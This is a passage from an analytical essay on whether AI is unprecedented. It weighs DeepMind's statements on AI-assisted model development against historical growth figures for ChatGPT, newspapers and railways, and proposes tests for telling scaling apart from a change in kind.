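DeepMind itself gave two different impressions in the autumn. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, though some components were "getting automated" while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It also reports that the company's index of AI capability had risen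 at a steady rate and that the new model, Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, described self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AI helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. DeepMind had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and said that Google would never give up human oversight entirely.

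The two statements can both be true. Suppose that building a model takes ten months, four for writing code and six for running experiments and deciding what to try next. AI that writes code ten times as fast would cut the four months to twelve days and the whole job to 6.4 months. That is a major gain, but AI that wrote code instantly would save only another twelve days, because the experiments and decisions would still take six months. Similarly, a fast telegram to Augsburg still had to wait for a messenger on foot. The loop speeds up and then settles at a new pace. It would keep accelerating only if AI also shortened the experiments and the decisions.

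The October safety report and the newspaper interview also had different readers, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking about four models, while the report dealt with one. If self-improvement had become a strong cause of progress by late November, progress should be outpacing the growth in computing power. DeepMind's October figures do not show this, and Kavukcuoglu's interview remarks are not measurements.

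### Does AI's speed of adoption settle the question?

People often cite the spread of OpenAI's ChatGPT as proof that AI is new. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*), and 1.2 billion in September 2026 (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*). That is twelvefold growth, or about 3.6 doublings, in 35 months.

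| What grew | From | To | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| American newspaper titles, 1790–1890 | 106 | 17,616 | 13½ years |
| American railway track, 1850–1860 | 9,000 miles | 30,000 miles | Just under 6 years |
| British newspaper sales, 1854–1864 | 90 million a year | 546 million a year | Just under 4 years |
| ChatGPT's weekly users, 2023–2026 | 100 million | 1.2 billion | About 10 months |

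The number of ChatGPT users doubled about seventeen times as fast as the number of American newspaper titles. That growth is already slowing. Users doubled every eight months up to October 2025, and since then the rate has been about one doubling every twenty months. The number of users cannot double three more times, because the world has too few people.

The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets one company's product against a whole industry. A single newspaper is a better match. Joseph Pulitzer bought the *New York World* in 1883, when it sold perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 copies, and it passed 100,000 the following year. That is a doubling every six or seven months, faster than ChatGPT. But the numbers were thousands of times smaller, and the *World* took many of its readers from other papers.

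ChatGPT also grew quickly because more than a billion people could already read and had an internet connection and a phone or computer. Nineteenth-century publishers had to wait for schools, towns, paper mills and railways. The ten-month doubling time therefore partly reflects how far the internet had already spread.

Even without these complications, the speed at which a technology spreads would not show whether it is unprecedented. British newspaper sales jumped after the repeal of a tax made papers cheaper, but the papers were much the same sort of thing as before. The Atlantic cable did something that no ship could do, yet few businesses used it for decades because it was expensive.

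A weekly user may have asked ChatGPT for only one recipe that week. The number of weekly users shows that people have tried ChatGPT and come back to it, but not that they have reorganised anything around it.

### New in kind or large in effect?

Some of the disagreement about AI comes from using "unprecedented" for both of these. Farrell and colleagues keep them apart. Steam and electricity are not cultural technologies but have had cultural effects, they write, and Wikipedia is a genuinely new cultural technology whose effects may be limited. The nineteenth century has examples of every combination:

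| | Large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| **New in kind** | The lasting ocean cables, for news agencies and shipowners | The Atlantic cable of 1858, which failed within weeks |
| **More of the same** | Railways, as a cheaper way to move American goods | The *Great Eastern*, five times the weight of any earlier ship |

If AI is a case of scaling, that is no reason to expect it to be harmless or slow. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's largest figure for the railways, more than a quarter of American productivity, is an estimate of scaling. Even if AI is new in kind, it won't necessarily change much.

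Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, which is more than most writers on either side have done. Some of their claims are easier to check than others. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", which events could prove wrong. His answer on the role of labour is that everything will change yet mostly stay the same, and it is hard to think of a future that would contradict this.

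Better tests would have to come out differently depending on who is right. These are some candidates:

| Where to look | What would suggest scaling | What would suggest a change in kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Progress keeps pace with spending on chips and staff | Progress pulls away from spending while people do less and less of the work |
| Organisations | Firms that stop checking AI's work have to start again | Firms run for years with nobody reviewing the separate steps |
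| Science | AI succeeds mainly where a computer can check the answer | AI picks the questions too, and specialists find the results worth having |
| Loss of access | People go back to the old methods and take longer | People find that the old methods can't do the job at all |

The last test is the easiest to run, because services fail and governments block them, but its results are easy to misread. A firm that dismisses its staff and then can't manage without AI has lost its old way of working, which may have been adequate.

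Job losses are a poor test of whether a technology differs in kind from earlier ones, because the railway put the long-distance mail coaches out of business by taking the same passengers along the same routes. Neither side should expect an early result from any of these tests. Someone who judged the steam press in 1824, ten years after *The Times* began to use it, would have seen one expensive newspaper printing faster than the others.
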